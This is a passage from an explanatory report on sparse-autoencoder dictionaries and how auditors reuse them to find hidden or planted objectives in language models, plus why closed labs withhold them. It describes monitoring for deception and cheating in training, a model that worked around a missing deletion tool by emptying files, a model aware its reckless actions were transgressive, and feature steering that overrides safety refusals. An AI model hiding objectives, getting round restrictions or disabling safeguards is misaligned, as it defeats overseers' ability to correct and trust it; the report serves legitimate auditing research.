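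McDougall and colleagues report that, for Gemma Scope 2, fine-tuning the base dictionaries on chats was faster than training new ones from scratch and kept the number of active features steadier. They also cite earlier DeepMind work in which few features had to be replaced when adapting a dictionary from a base model to its instruct version.

### When reuse fails

Reuse failed badly on the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from those of the base model. A base SAE explained 97 percent of the variance in the base model but −1,027 percent in a version fine-tuned further to write Python, which means that its error was more than eleven times as large as from guessing the average activation. An SAE for base Mistral 7B dropped only from 68 to 58 percent on a version fine-tuned for mathematics. The base SAEs for Gemma 4 E4B had also failed on the instruct version until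 they were trained further.

Comparing the two models' activations on the same text gives some warning that a dictionary may not transfer. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for the Gemma pair and 0.96 for the Mistral pair. But measuring the dictionary's error on the new model tests this directly and takes hardly any more work.

Some features can transfer even when the dictionary as a whole fails. In the Gemma case, about a tenth of the ordinary features sampled had activations that correlated above 0.8 between the two models. An auditor can't tell which ones without testing each feature.

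Besides fine-tuning open models, people also prune them, setting some of the weights to zero so that the models need less compute to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies the official Gemma Scope dictionaries to pruned models. On Gemma 3 1B with half the weights removed, the FVU rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with Wanda, a method that takes activations into account, and to 0.077 with a simpler method that removes the smallest weights. The simpler method also cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, so an auditor would see a much shorter list. An FVU of 0.011 is suspiciously low for a dictionary with 11 active features, and a few very large activations may be dominating the measurement. On Gemma 2, where the starting FVU was a more typical 0.267, removing 30 percent of the weights raised it to 0.283 with Wanda and 0.369 with the simpler method.

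### Why a new behaviour may have no feature of its own

Lieberum and colleagues speculated that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and that it might also add some chat-specific ones with little effect on next-token prediction. If so, the old dictionary could miss all the new features and still score well on reconstruction.

Galichin and colleagues found strong evidence for the first half of this idea. They took tokens on which the base and chat versions had clearly different activations (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which were 13 to 17 percent of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens they computed

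ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

A value below one means that the base SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The values were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's features described much of what had changed. But of the features active in either version on a token, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both.

Refusal is a good example of how this affects an audit. Earlier research had found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations, which is roughly the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the 64 features from the base SAE whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests.

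The best combination of those 64 features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, leaving about 74 percent of the direction's squared length unexplained. Yet removing that combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent. With 64 features chosen by their activity in the base model instead, the share fell only to about 70 percent. Only five features were in both sets.

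The base dictionary had no single feature for refusal, and it took at least 32 features to control the behaviour well. Labels written from base-model text would describe what those features did before chat training, so an auditor could read all 64 labels without thinking of refusal.

The same could happen with a hidden objective. If fine-tuning gives a model a direction that the base model never used, the old dictionary represents it with the existing features that overlap with it, and the rest becomes reconstruction error. If fine-tuning only recombines existing features, each feature will look ordinary by itself.

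An auditor with both versions of a model can therefore learn more from which features changed than from the labels alone. Narrow training may change only a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was fine-tuned on a mathematics dataset, the changes at layer 25 were concentrated in a small share of the features. Full chat training presumably changes many more.

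### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

A crosscoder can learn features from both versions at once, so it isn't limited to what the base model already had. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe it as a way to track how concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning. For models A and B with activations h_A and h_B on the same token, a simple version is

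f = σ(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A f

ĥ_B = D_B f

Both models share the list of feature strengths f, but each feature has one direction in D_A and another in D_B. A feature appears to be new in the chat model if its direction is long there and has almost no length in the base model.

The original training method can make features look new when they aren't. Its penalty on each feature is

λ f_j (‖d_A,j‖ + ‖d_B,j‖)

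where d_A,j and d_B,j are the feature's two directions. Training can lower the penalty by shortening either one. If the base model uses a concept only slightly, the saving can outweigh the small rise in reconstruction error, and the base direction shrinks to nothing. An auditor would then conclude that fine-tuning had added a concept that was there all along. Limiting the number of active features directly, as TopK does, removes this incentive.

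Galichin and colleagues report crosscoder features for tool use and apologies that seem to be specific to chat models. Fine-tuning may well create some features and repurpose others, so an auditor has reason to look for both. But a crosscoder covers only the models it was trained on, so auditing a third model means training another crosscoder, whose features have new numbers and no labels.

### From one generation to the next

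A dictionary for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,584 numbers per token as input, so it can't run on a model whose activations have a different length. Qwen2.5 7B also has 3,584 numbers per token, but the Gemma dictionary would give meaningless results on it because the two models learned different directions during training.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may have changed too. The twelfth token of a sentence could be a whole word in the old model and half a word in the new one, so an auditor has to line up the tokens before comparing activations. A model trained on newer data may also represent things the old one never learned.

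If the two models represent many of the same concepts, though, a linear map may be enough to translate between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole SAEs in this way. Let x be the old model's activation on a token and y the new model's. They fitted two maps,

x ≈ P y + p

y ≈ Q x + q

with an extra penalty if translating an activation there and back changed it. To read the new model, they translated y into the old model's space, applied the old SAE, and translated the result back:

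f(y) = σ(W_enc(P y + p) + b_enc)

ŷ = Q(W_dec f(y) + b_dec) + q

Multiplying this out gives an ordinary SAE for the new model, with encoder W_enc P and decoder Q W_dec. Each feature keeps its index, so an auditor can look up its old label and test whether it still fits.

When Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because the small model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the translated features can describe at most a 2,304-dimensional part of the large model's 3,584-dimensional space. They cannot describe anything the large model represents outside that part.

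The translated SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. In a transfer between two small Pythia models, training from the translated SAE took 30 to 50 percent fewer operations than training from scratch to explain about 90 percent of the variance. That count includes fitting the maps but not running the models to get their activations.

Single directions can be translated in the same way. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language and transferred them to Gemma 2 9B. This worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe feature directions in words. With small adapters, a describer built for a 27B model can also label features from 1B and 4B models.

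Chen and colleagues only tested pairs of different-sized models from the same family, trained on the same kind of data. They didn't transfer a dictionary from one generation to the next, such as from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and the FVU there would probably be higher than their 0.42.

### Finding one model's concepts in another family

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, tried a bigger jump. They started with a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B and looked for its concepts in GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid matching tokens, they recorded only the highest value that each SAE feature, and each neuron or coordinate of the other model, reached anywhere in a passage. From 500,000 passages they then fitted a matrix T that relates the two sets of values, limited to rotations and reflections:

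minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², with T Tᵀ = I

A_c holds the SAE's values and A_s holds the other model's. An auditor can pick labelled features in the SAE, such as those about chess, and use T to get the matching direction in the other model.

To test this, they checked whether the translated direction ranked passages in the same order as the original feature. Given one passage that activated the feature and one that didn't, the translated direction ranked the activating passage higher 81 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model and layer. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. The match is far better than chance, but an auditor reading the top passages would still find many that don't activate the original feature.

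One of their examples is close to an audit. They combined several Gemma features about secrets and deception and translated them into Llama 3.1 8B. This led them to two neurons at layer 12 of the base model that responded to related text. An auditor could use such a search to decide where to look in a model that has no dictionary.

Puri and colleagues estimate that their method makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper. The method kept most of its accuracy with only 50,000 passages. But it finds only concepts already in Gemma's dictionary, and because it fits whole passages, it is less suited to locating the word where a concept appeared.

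### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che's atlas, introduced in July 2026, is meant to help auditors of new models. It reuses one labelled dictionary and has a separate place for whatever that dictionary doesn't cover.

They first train a dictionary on a panel of k models that researchers have already studied. An encoder reads all their activations on the same token and produces one shared code, from which each model has its own decoder:

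z = E(h₁, …, h_k)

ĥᵢ = Dᵢ z

Training minimises the sum of the panel models' FVUs. After that, the atlas stays fixed and its features need labels only once. When a new model arrives, the auditor fits a single linear decoder D* that predicts the new model's activation h* from the panel's code:

ĥ* = D* z

The length of each column of D* shows how strongly the new model responds to a feature that already has a label. What the decoder can't predict is the residual,

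r = h* − D* z

and the auditor trains a second, smaller SAE on r. Its features describe parts of the new model that the panel doesn't account for, and they need new labels.

Wu and Che used instruct versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases with 65,536 features each, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, and then attached the missing model to each.

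They measured the fit by replacing a model's activations with the atlas reconstruction and computing the KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token predictions stay the same and grows as they change. The KL divergence was between 0.17 and 0.44 for the panel models, 0.43 for Mistral and 1.25 for Qwen. It was only about 0.18 for Qwen when Qwen was in the panel, so the poor fit came mainly from leaving it out of the panel.

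The atlas missed more than half the variance in both models, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. The paper also reports an FVU of 0.117 for a modified copy of Mistral on neutral text. The two Mistral figures may come from different ways of averaging, since the 0.59 is calculated separately for each dimension.

### Three planted objectives

For the main test, Wu and Che used small add-on weights to plant three objectives in both missing models, one at a time. The models learned to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, or to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each modified model, Wu and Che fitted a decoder on neutral text and trained a residual SAE on transcripts, some of which showed the objective. They then ranked the features by how much more active each was in the transcripts that showed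 the objective than in the rest.

On Mistral, they compared the result with a new SAE for the modified model and with a crosscoder between that model and Llama. The rank is the position of the first feature related to the planted objective. The ratio is the median, over the top six features, of activity with the objective present divided by activity without it.

| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank | Activation ratio |
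|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas with residual SAE | 52,622 tokens for the decoder and 360 transcripts for the SAE | 1 | 8.5 |

The atlas also ranked the planted objective first on Qwen every time. Wu and Che didn't train the other two methods on Qwen, so the comparison between methods covers only one model. The objective's ranks from those two methods also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 6 and 5 places.

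The training text may also have favoured the atlas. The residual SAE was trained on the transcripts that displayed the objective, while the other two methods were trained on 400 million tokens, far more than the transcripts contain, so most of their 4,096 features probably went to other subjects. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts and comparing the ranks would show whether the atlas itself helps. The gap might shrink in that test, since the activation ratios show that the other methods' top features separated the two kinds of transcript slightly better.

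More importantly, the auditor in this test already had prompts that brought out the objective and matching prompts that didn't. Reading a few transcripts about Lunaria Mousse would reveal the objective at once. The agents in AuditBench had to work out what was hidden without such prompts. The experiment shows that the residual can contain a clear feature for a behaviour that the panel lacks, but not that an auditor would find that feature without knowing what to look for.

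Wu and Che then subtracted the top six residual directions while the modified models generated answers. At a strength of 14, the planted objective still appeared in 59 percent of answers, but at 15 it appeared in 5 percent and at 16 in none. The sudden drop could mean that the subtraction disrupted the answers in general, and Wu and Che acknowledge that it can make them generic. Their control prompts don't settle this, because they checked the answers to those prompts for the planted objective, which was absent from the start.

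### A difference that nobody planted

The residual for unmodified Qwen included a group of features about emergency powers, media restrictions during unrest, and law and order. Wu and Che suppressed these features on political prompts they had chosen because Qwen always refused them or always framed its answer around public order. Refusals fell from 100 to 64 percent, and the public-order framing fell from 100 to 42 percent. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts were essentially unaffected.

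This is closer to a real audit because it found a political slant that no one had planted for the test. The finding comes from comparing Qwen with four models, all from Western developers. Wu and Che point out that the same features might not have stood out if the panel had included models trained more like Qwen.

### What the atlas can't do

An auditor has to run all four models in the panel during the audit, because the shared code is computed from their activations. Together the models have about 32 billion parameters, which take up about 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. A laboratory can manage that, but it is awkward for someone with one ordinary GPU.

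The code z doesn't depend on the new model. It records what the panel models represent on a given prompt, and D* translates that into the new model's space in the same way every time. If the new model represents the user's gender and the panel models don't, that information can appear only in the residual, not in the atlas features. Wu and Che therefore advise against treating an active atlas feature as evidence about the new model unless something else, such as an intervention, supports it.

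Faults that all the panel models share will look normal. If they all flatter users, the atlas will have features for flattery, and a new model that also flatters users won't stand out. An auditor can still find those features by reading their labels, but the residual won't reveal the problem.

Shared features that researchers have interpreted on some models can be useful for testing a suspicion about others. Wu and Che took atlas features linked to refusal and amplified them in the two models that the atlases hadn't been trained on. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28 to 58 percent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 percent in Qwen, while neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

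### A shared dictionary without the panel

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to run other models during an audit. It gives each model its own encoder and decoder, and all the models share the same numbered features. Half of the training steps select the active features using all the models jointly, and the other half use one randomly chosen model, which prepares each model to be used alone later. Training also requires each model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations, so feature 500 has to mean roughly the same thing in all of them.

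Researchers trained a shared dictionary on four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average when applied to each model alone, compared with 83.1 percent for separate SAEs.

To add a new model, the researchers froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder, which took 45 to 67 minutes on one GPU. They compared this with their own versions of the two earlier approaches. The table shows the variance each method explained as a percentage of the variance explained by a separate SAE for the new model.

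| Way of attaching the new model | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| New decoder only, as in Wu and Che's atlas | 79.5 | 88.1 |
| Linear alignment, as in Puri and colleagues' work | 69.2 | 67.0 |

The Qwen3.5 result is encouraging for reuse across model generations, because Qwen3.5 has a different architecture from the four models in the original group. The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B also attached without loss.

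Ognev and colleagues wrote one label for each shared feature and tested it on all four models. About 11 percent of these labels passed a strict test of whether text written from the label activates the feature, but labels for separate SAEs did no better, at 4 to 10 percent. Labels that passed on at least one model scored 0.85 on average across all four, so they mostly carried over. The features' effects on the models' output agreed less, with an average correlation of 0.48. An auditor can therefore reuse a label for what activates a feature with more confidence than a claim about how the feature affects the model's output.

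Nobody has shown that reusing a dictionary works on the models auditors care most about. The experiments covered only one layer, English text and very small models. The frozen dictionary also has no features for behaviour found only in the new model. An auditor could train a residual SAE on whatever the shared dictionary misses, as Wu and Che did with their atlas, but neither paper tests this combination.

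### How much work does reuse save?

All of these methods require the new model's activations, so they help only when the model's weights are open or its developer grants access. They differ in how much work the auditor has to do for each new model and how many models have to run during the audit.

| Method | Work when a new model arrives | Models to run during the audit | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
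| New SAE | Train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more | New model | All new |
| Base dictionary on a fine-tuned version | None, or more training on about 5 million tokens | New model | Old ones, after checks |
| Linear map | Run both models on the same text and fit the map | New model | Old ones, after checks |
| Reference atlas | Fit a decoder on about 53,000 tokens and train a residual SAE | New model and the panel | Old ones for the atlas, new ones for the residual |
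| SharedSAE | Train an encoder and decoder for about an hour | New model | Old ones, after checks |

Wu and Che's atlas saves little computing for models of this size. By the method used earlier to estimate training costs, running a 7B model on 400 million tokens and training a small SAE on the activations costs about $10. The atlas itself cost roughly $20 for 150 million tokens, so an auditor who distrusts the choice of panel could train another.

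Reuse saves more on labels. At the prices quoted earlier, labelling 65,536 features costs from $13 to about $1,500, and checking them all would cost several hundred dollars more. Reuse also keeps other auditors' findings about each numbered feature usable. For larger models and full suites, it could save substantial compute, but neither the atlas nor SharedSAE has been tried at that scale. An auditor of a 7B model can afford to borrow a labelled dictionary and also train a new SAE to check the results.

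## Why do closed frontier models have no public dictionaries?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained dictionaries on closed models but have not released them. Outside auditors would have little use for them anyway, because a dictionary takes the model's activations as input, and outsiders can't get those from a closed model.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues gave the technical details.

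| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest SAE | 34 million | 16 million |
| Share that stayed inactive over 10 million tokens | 65% | 7% |
| Position in the model | Halfway through | Five sixths of the way through |
| Published | Paper and web pages with example texts for features | Paper, training code, a viewer for GPT-4 features, and SAEs for GPT-2 small |
| Withheld | The SAEs | The SAE |

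About 12 million of Anthropic's features worked, compared with about 15 million of OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's total was larger. OpenAI did publish dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a far smaller model.

Anyone can read the feature pages, which show, for example, that Claude 3 Sonnet has features for backdoors in code, excessive praise, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. But Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of these features, because a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. They think it matters more when the features are active, which outsiders can't learn from a fixed set of examples.

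### What Anthropic has done with dictionaries since

OpenAI said in 2024 that it planned to test whether its SAE features could help monitor and steer its frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, describes its own monitoring. Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and used it to look for bad behaviour during the later stages of training.

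It started from a list of concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and found features for them by comparing pairs of texts. It then sampled training transcripts, recorded each feature's peak strength in each one, and flagged those in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded any group where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

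If the transcripts resemble the reference set, such a threshold flags about 1 percent of them for each feature even when the model behaves well. Anthropic can therefore use the flags to choose which transcripts to read, but the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves.

In one episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had removed its deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this. The solution was valid, so someone reading only the output might have accepted it. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. Alibaba's Qwen Team has used feature strengths directly as a training signal, but Anthropic reports that it never did. That makes it less likely that training taught Anthropic's model to behave this way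 without activating these features.

Anthropic has since put more emphasis on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a review in which an agent read suspicious transcripts and used an NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model had written.

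In May, Anthropic reported an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a planted motivation. An auditor with an NLA, but without the training data, identified the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. With other interpretability tools, the success rate stayed below 3 percent. But an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. SAEs need much less compute, so they may remain the tool for that monitoring for a while.

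Outsiders can read the conclusions of this work but can't check them. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. An auditor would want to know which tool produced this finding, how many transcripts it came from, and whether the same internal signals also appear when the model does something harmless.

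### A dictionary needs the model

If Anthropic published its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, an auditor would still have no activations to feed into it, because a chat interface returns only text. Running that text through an open model would produce that model's activations, which are incompatible with the SAE. The auditor could see which features have similar directions, but couldn't use the SAE to analyze a new conversation with Claude.

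The developer could instead run the SAE itself and send back a list of the most active features. This would be useful, but the list can omit features that strongly affect the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed features one at a time to measure their effect on the answer, "Sacramento". The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect. Ranked by how active they were, the Lakers feature was only 70th and the California feature 97th, so a list of the top 50 would have included neither.

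Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues did much better with attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the output. Eight of its top ten features were among the ten with the largest effects. They admit they picked a fairly favourable example, but it shows why an auditor needs more than a list of features. Attribution requires gradients from the model, and removing a feature requires changing the activations as the model runs.

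An auditor with that much access wouldn't need the developer's dictionary. By the earlier estimate, training one SAE for a 70B model would cost a few hundred dollars. An SAE for a frontier model would cost more, but the auditor could also use linear probes or other methods. A dictionary can't make up for missing activations, so outside auditors, who lack access to them, would gain more by asking for that access than by asking for the dictionary.

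Developers could also grant partial access. For example, Anthropic could publish the SAE along with the activations for the transcripts it discusses in a system card. Outsiders could then check which features were active and look for others that Anthropic didn't mention, though Anthropic would still choose the transcripts. If each activation were 8,192 numbers long, the activations for a million tokens would take up about 16 gigabytes.

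Developers of closed models also restrict some of the methods that work without activations. Prefilling did very well in the tests by Cywiński and colleagues, but Anthropic says external users generally can't use it with Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer Claude model.

### Would a dictionary give away the model's design?

OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for leaving out the GPT-4 SAE. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and that this is why they don't report its size. Their examples of what they withheld for this reason don't include the SAEs, so applying the same explanation to the SAEs is an inference.

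It is a reasonable inference, because publishing an SAE would partly break the secrecy about size. The decoder is a matrix with D rows and F columns, where F is the number of features and D is the length of the model's activations. Anyone who opened the file could read off D. In an ordinary transformer with L layers, the number of parameters is roughly

N ≈ 12 L D²

If D were 8,192, a model with 40 layers would have about 32 billion parameters and one with 120 layers about 97 billion. A competitor who knew only D could therefore estimate the model's size to within a factor of a few. They would learn less if the model were a mixture of experts, because the formula doesn't hold for those. Both companies also seem careful not to reveal L, since they give the position of their SAEs as a fraction of the model's depth rather than as a layer number.

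This objection applies only to releasing the file. If the developer ran the SAE on its own servers and returned feature numbers and strengths, D would stay secret.

A dictionary might also reveal something about the training data. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts seem to need larger dictionaries to get a feature, so a list of features gives a rough idea of which topics are common in the data. But Anthropic has already put many features online, with snippets from a dataset similar to part of its pretraining data, so this worry can't have been decisive.

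### Would it help competitors?

Competition is a weak reason for withholding the dictionary alone, though Anthropic gives it as a reason for keeping the model closed. OpenAI published its code, its training recipe and its measurements of how results improve with scale, which would help a rival lab much more than a dictionary that works only on GPT-4.

The case is stronger for activations because a competitor who collected them in bulk could train its own model to reproduce them, with thousands of numbers to learn from at each token instead of the one word that text provides. Neither company mentions this concern in its account of its SAEs, but it would explain why a developer might publish a paper about features and withhold the activations they are computed from. Limits on how many tokens an auditor can process would reduce the risk.

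An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model it explains, so publishing one for Claude would come close to publishing Claude. Anthropic released its training code and trained NLAs for several open models, much as OpenAI had released dictionaries for GPT-2. If developers continue to replace SAEs with tools like NLAs, their best tools for closed models will be even harder to share.

### Could people use features to remove safeguards?

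The work on Claude 3 Sonnet shows that amplifying a feature can override safety training. The model refused to write an email requesting money, but with a feature for scam emails set to ten times its highest observed strength, it asked for $1,000,000. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for making biological weapons and another for harmful content in general. When someone asked how to make methamphetamine, the harmful-content feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the model's response.

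Anthropic mentions safety only in general terms, so it is an inference that the company keeps its SAEs private for safety reasons. Safety concerns did lead Goodfire to remove harmful features from its Llama dictionaries.

Publishing a closed model's dictionary adds little danger by itself, because nobody can use it to steer the model through a chat window. Someone who had stolen the weights could use it that way, but they could also remove the model's safeguards by further training or train their own SAE.

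Access to the model is riskier. A user who can steer the model can try to switch off refusals. Even a user who can only read features could keep rewording a harmful request and watch whether the feature for harmful content weakens, which gives them more information than a plain refusal. A developer could manage this risk by vetting auditors, which isn't possible with a public download.

Goodfire thought its SAEs added little risk because the open models of 2024 were too weak to help much with things like biological weapons. McGrath and colleagues also promised to track such risks and develop safety evaluations as they scaled up, so they evidently expected that this assessment could change.

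In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. Goodfire's argument therefore can't justify letting the public steer such a model.

Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama can already weaken its safeguards by fine-tuning it, so an SAE adds little to what that person can do. With a closed model, however, outsiders would gain a new ability to steer it.

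### Is it too expensive?

Both companies describe the compute required as an obstacle to complete coverage. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They write that finding them all, in all the layers, with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did. OpenAI estimated that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

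Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew with roughly the 0.65 power of the number of features. The compute per token grows in proportion to the number of features, so the total grows with about the 1.65 power. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about three times as much compute, and going from 16 million features to a billion takes about 850 times as much.

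OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens. If GPT-4's activations have 12,288 numbers, as GPT-3's do, the training cost about $165,000 by the earlier method, plus the cost of running GPT-4. Training an SAE with a billion features would then cost about $140 million. Both figures are rough, because the activation length is a guess and good software can skip much of the computation for inactive features.

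Costs like these help explain why nobody has a complete dictionary for a frontier model, but not why the existing dictionaries are private, since the companies have already paid for them. If the model's activations had 8,192 dimensions, Anthropic's largest SAE would take up about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes per number, which costs about $22 a month to store.

### Do developers doubt that dictionaries are useful?

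Both companies expressed doubts when they announced their SAEs. Templeton and colleagues write that their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety. OpenAI acknowledged that many features were hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. Both companies present these problems as limits of the research, not as reasons to withhold anything.

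Such doubts don't seem to have stopped anyone from publishing. Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority, but months later it released Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic kept training SAEs, as its work on Claude Mythos Preview shows. A wish to keep control of the model and its activations seems to explain the companies' behaviour best, although neither has given this as its reason. The doubts do give auditors a reason to request activations rather than a dictionary, because activations can be used with whatever method turns out to work, while a dictionary supports only one.

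### What Gemma can reveal about Gemini

Gemini is Google's closed family of models, and Gemma is its open one. Google may well use similar methods and data for both, so an auditor might hope to learn about Gemini by studying Gemma with the Gemma Scope suites.

Studying an open model in place of a closed one works best for testing and practising methods. Anthropic first tested SAEs on a one-layer model, and eight months later it used the same basic approach to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. An auditor who has practised on Gemma would be better prepared if Google ever granted access to Gemini's activations.

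Auditors can also use Gemma to decide what to test in Gemini. Suppose an auditor discovers, by suppressing features in Gemma, that it flatters users more when they mention a prestigious job. The auditor can then ask Gemini the same questions twice, claiming to be a surgeon the first time and a cleaner the second. If Gemini flatters the surgeon more, the transcripts are enough to prove it. The work on Gemma saves time, but it isn't evidence about Gemini.

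Running Gemini's answers through Gemma shows how Gemma represents the text, not what Gemini represented while generating it. This is true even if a feature for deception activates on one of Gemini's sentences. Information that Gemini represented but left out of the answer can't be recovered this way.

Finding nothing in Gemma is very weak evidence that Gemini has no hidden behaviour. In the earlier example, finding nothing in a search with a 50 percent chance of exposing hidden behaviour lowered a 10 percent suspicion to 5.3 percent. Suppose the search covers only Gemma, and a behaviour hidden in Gemini has a 40 percent chance of being in Gemma too. The search then has only a 20 percent chance of exposing it, and finding nothing lowers the suspicion about Gemini from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. The 40 percent figure is invented, and the real chance could be much lower for behaviour that comes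 from Gemini's own later training.

Good results on Gemma also don't show how well a dictionary would work on Gemini. Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family, dictionaries for larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. A dictionary wide enough for Gemma 3 27B may therefore be too narrow for a frontier model.

The models in that comparison shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, which would make them much better stand-ins for GPT-4 than GPT-2 small. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemma is that close to Gemini. Google could find out by fitting a linear map between the two models' activations and measuring how well Gemma's features carry over to Gemini. It could publish the scores without revealing Gemini's size or activations.

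## What can an outside auditor do when new models arrive every few weeks?

An auditor can usually learn something useful about a new model within a week or so of its release, but rarely with a dictionary made for that model. Public dictionaries have come out between five weeks and nine months after the models they describe. For a new open-weight model, an auditor can use quicker tools, some of which take less than a day to set up. For a closed model, an auditor can work only with text, even when many dictionaries exist for other models.

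### How late the dictionaries come

The table compares each model's release date with the date of its first substantial dictionary release.

| Model | Model released | First dictionaries | Dictionaries released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | 27 June 2024 | Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | Llama Scope | Late October 2024 | About 14 weeks |
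| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 December 2024 | Goodfire's SAE (one layer) | 10 January 2025 | 5 weeks |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | 19 December 2025 | 40 weeks |
| Qwen3.5 (2B to 35B) | February to March 2026 | Qwen-Scope | 30 April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | No suite by November 2026 | | Over 30 weeks so far |

Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page gives February 2025 for the Llama 3.3 SAE, but Goodfire announced it on 10 January. Qwen (2026) announced Qwen-Scope two months after the release of the newest models it covers, but the suite also includes SAEs for Qwen3 models that were already a year old. Individuals can release SAEs faster than companies. Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 appeared about two months after the model, though they cover very few layers.

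A delay in releasing a suite matters more when the next model is about to arrive. Gemma 2 was Google's current open family for 258 days, and a suite was available for 224 of them. Gemma 3 was current for 386 days, but McDougall and colleagues released its suite, Gemma Scope 2, only 104 days before Gemma 4 came out. A late suite still has some value because people keep using open models for years. An auditor working for a hospital that runs Gemma 3 can use Gemma Scope 2 today.

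Auditors who can't run a large model may have to wait even longer. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B was public in January 2025, but Neuronpedia did not start running the model for visitors until that November.

### How fast the models come

These are some of the main releases from August to November 2026, with the day of the month in brackets.

| Month | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
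| August | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13) | Muse Glimmer (10), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (13), Hy4 preview (28) |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), GPT-6 Astra (3), Grok 4.7 (21), Claude Opus 5.5 (22) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (10), MiMo-V2.6-Pro (22) |
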